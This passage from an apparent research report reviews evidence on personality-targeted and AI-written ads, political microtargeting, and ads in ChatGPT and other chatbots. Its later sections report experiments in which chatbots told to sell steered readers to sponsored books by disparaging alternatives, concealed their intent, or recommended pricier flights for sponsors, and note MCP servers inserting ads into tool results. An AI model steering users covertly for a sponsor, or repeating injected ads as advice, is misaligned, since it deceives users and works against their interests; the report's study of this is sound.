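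Extraverts and people high in openness preferred ads written for their own personality trait, both for iPhones and for Nike trainers. Matching by conscientiousness worked for the phone but not for the trainers, and matching by agreeableness never worked. In one study, telling some participants that an AI had written the ads to appeal to particular personalities made no clear difference to their preferences. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result for political ads. Both findings count against the idea that tailoring works only when people don't know about it.

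People may prefer an ad without buying the product, so Matz, Teeny and colleagues also asked what they would pay. In one study, each participant judged several iPhone ads in turn. Someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average would pay about $33 more for the phone in the extravert ad. The researchers then ran a stricter, preregistered test, whose plan they had published in advance. Each of 320 people saw only one iPhone ad, as they might in a social media feed. Those whose ad matched their personality still rated it as more effective, but the effect on what they would pay was close to zero and could easily have been chance. The match seems to have mattered much less when people had no other ads for comparison.

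*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people say a message is and their attitudes or intentions. Such ratings are therefore somewhat informative, but they leave most of the variation unexplained, and people don't always buy what they intend to buy.

### AI against human writers

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, December 2025) compared ads made by AI with ads made by people. The first study used GPT-3.5, already an old model, to write two one-line ads for an imaginary phone, one for people high in openness and one for people high in neuroticism, meaning a tendency to worry. The 400 participants chose their favourite from these two ads and two written by people. The AI ads got 51.1% of the choices and the human ads 48.9%, effectively a tie.

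The second study used newer models (GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Llama 4), added AI-generated pictures and dropped the personality matching. Each ad used a general persuasion technique. 800 people each chose between one AI ad and one human ad.

| Technique | Chose the AI ad |
|---|---|
| Authority, such as expert endorsement | 63.0% |
| Consensus, or the product's popularity | 62.5% |
| Cognition, or reasons and features | 59.5% |
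| Scarcity, such as a limited-time offer | 51.5% |
| All four | 59.1% |

The scarcity result could be due to chance, but the other three are statistically clear. The test was smaller than its 800 participants suggest, because it used only one pair of ads for each technique, or four AI ads and four human ones in total. One of the researchers picked each AI ad from the output of the three models. Four different human ads might have won. The results suggest that current models can produce ads people like at least as much as some professional-looking work, and better models have since replaced the ones in the study.

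In the study by Meguellati and colleagues, participants who recognised the AI ad were almost evenly split in which ad they had chosen. Of the 467 who correctly identified it, 235 (50.3%) had chosen the AI ad and 232 (49.7%) the human one. The researchers conclude that people still preferred AI ads when they recognised them as AI, but their figures don't support this. They compare the 50.3% with the 40.9% of all participants who chose the human ads, when they should compare it with the 49.7% of the same group who did. Among participants who guessed wrong, 71.5% had chosen the AI ad. This doesn't show that knowing about the AI put people off, because participants guessed after they had chosen, and some may have assumed that the ad they liked less was made by AI.

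Sales are a harder test of advertising text than preference surveys. Matz, Teeny and colleagues cite research in which automatically generated product descriptions, screened by people, increased both clicks and sales on shopping sites. This supports the view that AI can write commercially useful text, but it provides little evidence about tailoring text to personality, because the descriptions were generic.

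### Personal fit or better writing?

The first study by Meguellati and colleagues gives limited evidence of how the two compare. People high in openness rated the AI ad written for them 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.71 from other people. But worriers did not prefer the ads written for worriers, whoever wrote them, and on average rated them slightly lower than everyone else did. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that an ad that touches on people's anxieties makes them defensive. If so, the ad reworded for an anxious viewer, which seemed the clearest case of hidden influence in the second section, may also be rather ineffective.

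Across all 400 participants, regardless of personality, the two openness ads took 58% of the choices among the four ads. The most popular ad got 32% and the least popular 17%, and humans wrote both. So the theme and the quality of the writing made a large difference even without matching ads to personality. Meguellati and colleagues also cite political experiments in which personalisation added little to a well-written general message.

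Better writing therefore seems a more dependable way to improve ads than matching them to people's personalities. It works on a broad audience, needs no personal data and doesn't rely on software to judge someone's character correctly. The evidence for personality matching is weaker but not negligible, and it is strongest for extraversion and openness. The personality experiments do not test simpler kinds of matching, such as showing running shoes to runners.

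Measuring either gain in actual purchases would take a very large experiment. Suppose an ordinary ad raises the purchase rate from 1.8% to 2.0%, and an AI version is 10% more persuasive, raising the rate to 2.02%. By the formula Lewis and Rao use, reliably detecting the extra 0.02 points would take almost nine million people in each group, even if the delivery system showed both versions to the same mix of people. University researchers cannot easily recruit 18 million shoppers, which is one reason they ask a few hundred people for ratings instead. A platform the size of Meta can run such a test, and it also controls the delivery system that would otherwise bias the comparison.

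## How much do targeted ads change political beliefs and votes?

A shop can count its sales, but ballots are secret, so a political campaign never learns which of the people who saw its ads voted for its candidate. Consultants can therefore promise a great deal with little risk that anyone will prove them wrong.

### What did Cambridge Analytica do?

Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy involved in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, made the best-known promises about targeted political ads. According to Open Rights Group's *Bigger than Cambridge Analytica*, the firm claimed that it held thousands of data points on each American voter and that it could use them to manipulate how people voted.

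Cambridge Analytica's selling point was targeting ads by personality. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, had built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it, and the app also collected data on their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all by Facebook's estimate. Kogan combined the quiz results with users' "likes" to predict the personalities of friends who hadn't taken it. His company supplied data on about 30 million American voters to Cambridge Analytica's parent, SCL, which matched the data to voter files and consumer records and scored each person on partisanship and other traits. Campaigns could then aim ads at clusters of people with similar scores.

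The ICO (2020) reconstructed this method from seized computers and more than 300,000 documents, and described it in a final letter to Parliament. SCL had claimed in its marketing to have "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration. In the letter's list of datasets, which may be incomplete, no file covered more than 160 million people, and someone who appeared in every file would have had about 4,100 data points. The personality data consisted of ten data points each for 30 million people.

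Cambridge Analytica's analysts mostly used free, standard software and tested a series of common model types. Their predictions had some success with the people whose data had trained the models, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the firm's staff doubted its leaders' public statements. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, told the New Statesman (2020) that many social scientists had long considered the firm "snake oil".

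But the inquiry was about data protection and did not measure votes. In 2018 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, wrote that "we may never know" whether the targeting influenced anyone's vote, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018). The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of the data in the 2016 presidential election but could not establish which data went into which campaign. It ruled out any use of Kogan's data in the Brexit referendum, because the data he passed on was about American voters. Facebook paid a £500,000 fine. The scandal is good evidence that companies misused personal data, but it does little to establish whether targeted ads persuade voters.

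### An experiment on two million voters

Four years later, a campaign did withhold its ads from a random control group. Acronym, a left-leaning American organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on ads against Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It chose people whom a statistical model placed between 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale of support for Trump, and later narrowed the audience to people who knew less about politics. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared the voting records of 1,711,547 people assigned to see the ads with those of 287,735 people in the control group. Facebook could identify about 60% of the people it was supposed to reach, and showed them an average of 754 ads each.

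Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower in the group assigned to see the ads, with an uncertainty range from 0.30 points lower to 0.17 higher. But the ads seemed to raise turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden (scores of 30 to 40) and lower it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump (60 to 70). The 0.7-point difference between these effects was narrowly statistically significant.

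Suppose that a score of 35 means a 35% chance of preferring Trump, and that the ads affected a typical mix of people. Among 100,000 Biden leaners, the ads bring out 400 more voters, 260 for Biden and 140 for Trump, a net gain of 120 votes for Biden. Among 100,000 Trump leaners, they keep 300 at home, which gives Biden a net gain of 90. His total gain is 210 votes from 200,000 people. At about $2.70 for each person on Acronym's list, each of those votes costs more than $2,500. This estimate leaves out anyone who switched sides, because voting records don't show whom people voted for.

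Even the 0.7-point figure is uncertain. The researchers had planned to compare people by party registration, but this was missing for 72%. They registered the new comparison, by Trump support, after seeing early voting data but before the final turnout figures. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the results in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*. With a different statistical method, they found larger effects, including a significant one on average turnout, so the finding of no average effect depends partly on the method.

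### What happens when all the ads disappear?

Acronym's control group still saw everyone else's ads. According to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Acronym accounted for only 0.68% of Facebook spending on federal races in those months. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding one organisation's ads to many others.

In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested the combined effect of all political ads on the two platforms. With Meta's cooperation, they recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and removed all political ads from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for the last six weeks before the 2020 election. Another Facebook group lost only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters or lookalike audiences. Facebook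 users with unchanged feeds saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Meta employees were among the authors, but the academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

The researchers measured nine main outcomes, including political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, turnout and vote choice. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, neither kind of removal had a statistically significant effect on any of them. This is strong evidence that the ads had little effect on attitudes and knowledge. The data rule out an effect on knowledge larger than about a fifteenth of the gap between college graduates and people without a degree.

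The results for votes are less conclusive. Democrats mostly saw Democratic ads and Republicans mostly saw Republican ones, so the effects on the two groups could cancel out in an overall average. Allcott and colleagues therefore also estimated how far the ads moved people towards their own party. Their best estimate was a gain of two net votes per 100 Facebook users, with a range from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 4.2. Campaigns had spent only about $1.39 per user on the ads, so the upper limit works out at 30 votes per $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of six for television ads. The results are therefore consistent with the ads having no effect or with their winning five times as many votes per dollar as television ads.

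Turnout is uncertain too. Participants' own reports rule out an effect of more than about 0.7 percentage points, but official voting records are consistent with anything from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 1.3. (The paper labels these figures as percentage points but prints them as proportions.)

The effects may be weak partly because most of the ads didn't try to persuade anyone. Of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw, 46% asked for donations and 26% aimed to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. Campaigns used their data largely to find supporters and ask them for money.

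### Does tailoring beat one good ad?

Neither experiment compared targeted ads with untargeted ones, but *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, by Ben Tappin and four colleagues, did. MIT News describes the research in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In 2022, the researchers tested many video ads for two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income. More than 23,000 people either watched one of the ads or received only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on whom. They then showed over 5,000 new people an ad chosen by the model, the ad that had done best overall, or one picked at random.

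Choosing each person's ad by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best ad. If the best ad moved opinion by five points, the chosen ads would move it by as much as 8.5. Using up to four characteristics added nothing. This suggests that ordinary targeting, which a campaign can do with a voter list, can work, and it counts against the claim that thousands of data points give a campaign special power. The advantage varied between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment. Participants had agreed to watch the ads and gave their opinions in a survey, whereas people on Facebook can scroll past.

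The model learned from thousands of people's answers, an advantage that real campaigns often lack. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that Facebook can see whether someone bought a product and use that to improve its targeting, but reliable data on attitudes and votes is much harder to get. Campaigns do run survey tests to fill this gap. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such tests, in which 51 American campaigns tried 617 ads on over 500,000 people.

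### Messages written by language models

Tappin and colleagues could only choose among existing ads. A language model can write a new message for every voter, which would remove the main practical obstacle to microtargeting.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write arguments of about 200 words for 8,587 Americans while they took a survey. Some people received a generic argument, some received one tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as age, religion and party, and some received one tailored to false facts. A control group read nothing. The table gives the increase in support for the position argued, in percentage points.

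| Issue | Generic | Tailored | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The generic argument did at least as well as the tailored one on average, and significantly better on China and NATO. Tailoring to nine facts about a person worked no better than tailoring to one. Arguments tailored to false facts had half the effect of the generic argument, so a campaign with unreliable data could do worse by personalising its messages than by sending everyone the same one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may model the views of, say, a religious Democrat only crudely. That would help explain why their result differs from Tappin's, since GPT-4's tailoring relied on guesses about what would appeal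 to each person, while Tappin's model used evidence of what had worked on similar people.

Other experiments also found no clear advantage from personalising messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI-written messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither tailoring them nor letting people discuss the issue with the AI was demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a test by Lin and colleagues around a Polish presidential election, in which broad arguments worked as well as personalised ones.

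The main evidence on the other side is *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which matched AI-written political ads to people's personalities. It estimates that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000, enough to decide many elections. But it counted people as persuaded if they rated an ad above three out of five for persuasiveness. As *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes, the study did not assess whether the ads changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour, so its estimate does not show how many votes would change.

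Bigger models may not change this much. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and their advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic, which smaller models sometimes failed to do. Today's models are far more capable than any in that test, so for them this is only a prediction. It also applies only to fixed messages, which cannot answer a reader's objections.

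### How could small effects still matter?

Very few votes can decide an election. In 2016, Trump won Michigan by 0.27%, Pennsylvania by 0.72% and Wisconsin by 0.77%, and most experiments could not detect effects that small. But both sides advertise, and an ad campaign decides a close election only if it gives one side a net advantage. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook ads in 2016 changed turnout enough to affect the result.

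Ads might also affect turnout more than opinion, since staying at home is easier than changing sides. Aggarwal and colleagues' results give this some support, and Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*. About 13,500 Americans installed software that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers identified 59,771 showings of ads that discouraged voting, including calls for a boycott, false voting instructions, attacks on a voter's own side and promotion of third parties. Non-white voters in mostly minority counties of battleground states saw the most of these ads. People who had seen them were 1.86 percentage points less likely to vote than similar people who hadn't.

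This is good evidence of who received the ads but weaker evidence of their effects, because nobody assigned them at random. Turnout among people who saw them did not differ significantly from turnout among people who saw no political ads. The estimated effect of 17 points on the most heavily targeted group is many times larger than any effect in the randomised experiments, which suggests that the groups differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues also equate the average effect with 4.7 million lost votes. That figure is 1.86% of about 250 million people, roughly the whole voting-age population, so it would be right only if every adult had seen the ads. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) describes randomised trials of three campaigns that instead encouraged people to register, which reached many people but had no effect on how many registered.

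Targeting also lets a campaign tell different groups incompatible things without the groups finding out. A Russian organisation, for example, exploited this by posing as an African American group and using Facebook's interest categories to tell Black voters to boycott the election, while aiming other messages at other parts of the political spectrum. Experiments on the average effect of an ad don't measure this harm, which is that voters and opponents can't check or answer what others hear. We don't know how often ordinary campaigns contradict themselves in this way, or whether it wins them votes.

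Finally, the delivery system may make it more expensive to reach the other side. Suppose a campaign bids $2 for a click, and the system predicts that 2% of its supporters will click but only 0.5% of its opponents. Its bid is then worth four cents each time the ad is shown to a supporter and one cent each time it is shown to an opponent, so it would have to bid $8 per click to compete as strongly for opponents. In *Ad delivery algorithms: The hidden arbiters of political messaging* (2021), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought political ads on Facebook and found that reaching people cost more when their inferred politics clashed with the ad, especially on small budgets. This is experimental evidence of a price difference, but there is no such evidence that the difference affects beliefs or votes. Campaigns' own choices also separate the audiences on each side. Depending on the definition,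 between 73% and 90% of the presidential ads in Allcott and colleagues' Facebook control group used the campaigns' own data.

### Is the danger overstated or understated?

People who think the alarm about targeted political ads is overstated can point out that it began with a firm's sales claims, which did not hold up when checked. When researchers removed every political ad from people's feeds, attitudes barely changed. Using more personal data has repeatedly failed to make messages more persuasive, even when a language model wrote them. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) argue more generally in *Big if true* that the view of voters as easily swayed by minor stimuli is poorly supported. This case is convincing for an American presidential election, where most people know the candidates and hear about them every day.

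The evidence that targeted ads have little effect on votes is much less convincing for a primary, a local election or a referendum on an unfamiliar subject. Allcott and colleagues expect that ads could have larger effects earlier in a campaign and in less polarised contests. They estimate that ads in one Mexican municipal election won 23 votes per 1,000 showings, compared with less than one in their own experiment, though the Mexican figure is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. GPT-4's generic argument moved opinion on China sanctions by 12 points, at least for the few minutes the survey lasted, and almost anyone can now produce such arguments for little money. Ads may have their largest effects in contests such as town council elections, where researchers are least able to detect them because there are too few voters for a two-million-person experiment.

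## What changes when the ad comes through a chatbot?

Most of the ads in the experiments so far were fixed messages. A chatbot can ask what someone wants and answer their objections, often while they are still deciding. Conversational advertising means placing ads beside a chatbot's replies or weaving them into the replies, and the difference matters a great deal.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which shoes to buy for a marathon. It might recommend three pairs on their merits and show a labelled card from a shoe shop underneath. She can ignore the card and still use the advice. Or a manufacturer might pay the chatbot to recommend the manufacturer's shoes, praise their cushioning and say that rival pairs wear out quickly. She can't ignore this ad separately, because it is the advice. ChatGPT uses cards, but the most alarming experimental results come from promotion included in the advice itself.

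### ChatGPT's ads

OpenAI was reluctant to put ads in its chatbot, ChatGPT. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). By July 2025 he was "not totally against" them, according to Digiday, and on 9 February 2026 the company began showing them in the United States.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules for ads. They appear to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. OpenAI does not show them to people on more expensive plans, or to anyone who says they are under 18 or whom its software predicts to be under 18. Free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. Each ad carries a "sponsored" label and appears separately from the answer, and OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.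 Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an ad but do not see the chats.

ChatGPT's ad system chooses ads based on the topic of the current conversation and the person's past interactions with ads. If she allows it, it also uses her earlier chats and the facts stored about her in ChatGPT's memory. The ads are therefore partly behavioural unless she has turned personalisation off, in which case they are contextual.

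OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics, but someone has to decide which conversations count as being about health. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) reproduces a real example in which a user asked how to build muscle and ChatGPT showed an ad for high-protein meals. The ad is reasonable for most people who ask that question, though perhaps not for someone with an eating disorder.

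OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. In May, the company let advertisers buy ChatGPT ads themselves and pay by the click (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By 31 August, it had tens of thousands of advertisers and ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). By October, the ads had reached 89 countries. The business is still much smaller than Meta's, which brings in $1 billion from ads in about a day and a half.

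### From conversation to card

In October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) described how the system picks an ad.

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to look up possible ads.
2. A language model reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Further software checks each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. It also applies targeting and policy rules, keeps campaigns within budget and removes duplicates.
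4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A last check can drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late.

A separate model then writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls the fourth step a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. OpenAI does not give the formula, but auctions of this type usually multiply each bid by a relevance score and charge the winner just enough to beat the runner-up. For example, if a meal-kit company bids $4 with a relevance score of 0.5 and a gym bids $5 with a relevance score of 0.3, the meal-kit company wins by 2.0 to 1.5. It pays $3 a click, because $3 × 0.5 equals the gym's 1.5. The gym would have to bid more than $6.67 to win.

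In February, OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a chat, it would show the most relevant ad first. An auction lets a higher bid make up for some lack of relevance. OpenAI also promised guardrails against narrow targeting, but by August it offered custom audiences, as Meta does. These changes don't break the promise about answers, but they make the ads more like those on other platforms.

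Advertisers can also write "context hints", which describe what they offer, who might want it and when. Users never see these hints. Zhang and colleagues tested AI-written hints on stand-in ranking systems because they had no access to OpenAI's. Adding hints moved an ad up by roughly half a place to just over one place, usually among about ten candidates. Advertisers can describe a person's weakness in a hint as easily as a need, so the potential for harm depends a good deal on which hints OpenAI accepts.

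The best outside evidence on ChatGPT's ads comes from an audit by Emma Lurie and three colleagues, reported in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They used 91 simulated accounts and recorded 3,602 ads in 127,801 conversations, or about one for every 35. Some ads had no obvious connection to the question, and accounts representing people on lower incomes were more likely to see ads.

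OpenAI runs its ad services on separate models and code from those that write ChatGPT's replies. If this description is accurate, an advertiser cannot change an answer by bidding more. The answer can still help the advertiser. In one example, ChatGPT's reply about building muscle discussed protein, and an ad for high-protein meals appeared just below it. Nobody paid for the advice, but its authority helps the ad. Even with this separation, OpenAI could train a future model to talk about products in a way that suits advertisers, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

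### Which other chatbots carry ads?

Google puts ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), these ads arrived on desktop in May 2025 and had spread to eleven more countries by December. But in January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its chatbot app, Gemini, as Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*.

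Microsoft shows ads in Copilot, while the AI search company Perplexity has dropped them, according to the guide *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, attacked AI ads in a Super Bowl commercial just as ChatGPT's were arriving. Its refusal to run ads probably costs it less than the same decision would cost OpenAI. Battelle (2026), in *Again, What About the AI Ads?*, describes Anthropic as the leader in AI for getting work done, a market where customers are used to paying. Forrester expects Anthropic's ad-free status to be temporary, in *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*.

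### What if the chatbot tries to sell?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested promotion inside chatbot conversations. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot searched the catalogue and showed its recommendations in a row that people could swipe through.

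Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better on average than the others. People who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The researchers compared five versions of the shop.

| Version | Picked a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
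| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion by a model told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no statistically significant difference to how often people chose sponsored books, but telling the chatbot to persuade people had a large effect. With neutral descriptions, 73% of people chose an unsponsored book, and persuasion shifted nearly half that number to a sponsored one. The five models did not differ significantly.

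The models praised sponsored books almost without exception, wrote 67 more words about them on average and often explained why they suited the reader. They also raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. Outright false claims were rare. The conversations in which the model disparaged the alternatives most were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice. Disparagement was more strongly linked to sponsored choices than personalisation was. The models chose their own tactics, so the comparison does not prove that disparagement caused the choices. But it suggests that a chatbot could steer people towards a sponsor's product without saying anything false about it, just by describing the alternatives unenthusiastically.

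Models told to hide their intent were less one-sided and therefore less persuasive. They still beat the neutral chatbot by about 14 points, and fewer people noticed the intent.

These effects aren't directly comparable to the 5% median lift in purchases from Facebook's experiments, although they look far larger. Facebook's tests counted extra purchases, whereas everyone in the book experiment had to choose a book and nobody paid for it. Persuading someone who is about to pick a free novel to take a different one is much easier than persuading someone who doesn't want a novel to buy one.

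### The book or a dollar

To test whether the persuaded readers valued their choices, Salvi and colleagues let participants keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. If the chatbot had merely worn people down, they should have been more likely to take the money. But the share who kept the book was similar across versions, at 30% to 39%, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

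The researchers overstate their result when they conclude that the models produced genuine conviction. More than 60% of people in every version preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost several times as much, and when a pilot offered $2, almost everyone took the money. Persuaded readers seem to have liked their books about as much as other readers did, but few people in any version liked their book very much. Choices that matter so little are easy to change, so a chatbot might have much less success with a mattress or a pension, and the experiment didn't test anything of that kind.

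The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, explained the purpose of the study and offered the same choice again. Among people who had used the search page, the share who kept their book fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. It fell by 3.2 points after the neutral chat and by about five points in each of the three persuasion versions. Only about a third had kept the book the first time, so a five-point fall means that roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. That most still kept the book after learning how they had come to choose it could be evidence that the persuasion did little harm, or that people defend a choice once they have made it.

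### Do labels help?

Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one, so labels may help somewhat, but they clearly do not undo the persuasion. The comparison is slightly flawed because the researchers tested the labels in a second round in February 2026, which began on the day ChatGPT's ads launched, and compared the results with a group from January. Publicity about chatbot ads could have made the later group more suspicious.

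To measure detection, Salvi and colleagues first asked people whether they had noticed any bias or steering, and scored anyone who said no as zero. The rest named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Among people who faced open persuasion without labels, 22.3% noticed something, and their guesses were 80% accurate. This gives the overall score of 17.9%, which is low mainly because most people noticed nothing.

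For the group with labels, the 35.1% probably understates what people knew. Someone who read the "Sponsored" label and thought the advice was fair could truthfully answer that she had noticed no bias, and would score zero. The researchers similarly suggest that people noticed the label but did not use it to judge the chatbot's arguments. A reader can learn from a label that a company has paid, but not that the model has left out the best points about the other four books. In some conversations, the model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

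ChatGPT's current ads most resemble the neutral chat in this experiment, in which a paid item gets a prominent place but no persuasive text. That version did no better than a search page. The sponsored books were unlabelled and appeared among the recommendations, while ChatGPT's cards sit below the answer, which should, if anything, make the cards less effective. The 61% figure therefore measures what a company could achieve by instructing its model to sell, and citing it as the effect of ChatGPT's ads would be wrong.

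### Other tests of sponsored replies

Models may also recommend a worse deal to favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a mild instruction to favour a sponsor led most of 23 leading models to recommend a flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper reproduces the test and proposes that users defend themselves by asking for a table, which takes a prompt of about thirty tokens (short pieces of text). This sharply reduced the sponsored recommendations in 12 models, perhaps because a table puts the prices side by side. The prompt is easy to try, but a traveller has to think of it, and Salvi's participants seldom suspected that they had any reason to use one.

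*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested people's reactions to a chatbot that put personalised product ads in its replies. Its 179 participants struggled to spot unlabelled ads and rated the replies containing them more highly. Once the researchers disclosed the ads, participants judged them manipulative. The models did only about 2% worse on some standard tests when they also had to advertise, so users could not detect the ads from a drop in quality.

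*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four positions for the same ad: before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. The researchers used 258 conversations, showed the ad with and without a "Sponsored" label, and collected 18,576 judgments from people who compared the versions in pairs. People tended to like the reply less when the ad's position made it more visible. Labelling the ad shifted their preference towards placing it at the end of the reply, where OpenAI puts its ad cards.

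That favours OpenAI's design, but Ai and colleagues also show why an advertiser might want a different one. Advertisers need people to notice their ads, but readers prefer ads in positions where they notice them less. An unlabelled ad in the middle of an answer avoids this conflict by getting attention without looking like an ad. However, the people who made these judgments compared two versions side by side, and most users would see only one.

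### Will the ads stay outside the answer?

OpenAI has strong financial reasons to seek more revenue from its ads. It had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT*. Battelle mentions OpenAI's promise of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, a hundred times the rate it had reached in August.

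Cards below the answer may not earn that much. The State of Brand, a marketing site that cites Adweek, gives an early click rate of 0.91%, about a seventh of its benchmark for Google search. The figure is second-hand and the format was new, but later reports also suggest that OpenAI had more ad space than it could sell. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reported price cuts, and its *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* describes deals with two outside ad companies. A recommendation inside the answer would be much harder to overlook than a card.

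The anonymous guide *How do ChatGPT ads work?* says that The Information reported in December 2025 on internal OpenAI mock-ups in which sponsored content could take priority in replies. OpenAI denied that the mock-ups reflected its plans. The guide also says that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at the company, resigned two days after the ads launched because she thought they endangered the trust people place in ChatGPT when they confide in it.

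So far OpenAI has added ad formats around the answer. In August it said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach users. In September, its *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks an ad start a conversation with a business-sponsored agent. In October, its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

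Sponsored Agents let advertisers persuade people through conversation without changing ChatGPT's own answers. Someone who clicks on a shoe company's ad knows whose agent she is talking to, as she would with a salesman in its shop, which is more honest than a hidden recommendation. But the book experiment gives little reason to think knowing about sponsorship protects people from a model's arguments. The agent's effect will depend partly on whether she can return to ChatGPT and get an impartial opinion of what the agent said.

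Ads can also enter a chatbot's answer without the chatbot's maker selling them. Many chatbots fetch information through MCP servers, programs that connect a model to outside tools and data. *Ads for Agents* (2026) found that some of these servers put ads in the results they return. The model reads the ad together with the data and may repeat it as advice. OpenAI's separation of its own ad system does not prevent this.

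The main restraint on OpenAI is the risk of losing customers who are worth more to it than advertisers. It told investors to expect more than $17 billion from ChatGPT's consumers in 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), and $1 billion a year from ads is small beside that. Subscribers who stopped trusting ChatGPT's recommendations could move to a rival without ads, and Anthropic has already paid for a Super Bowl commercial promoting that option. This restraint would weaken if ads earned more than subscriptions, as they presumably would at $100 billion.

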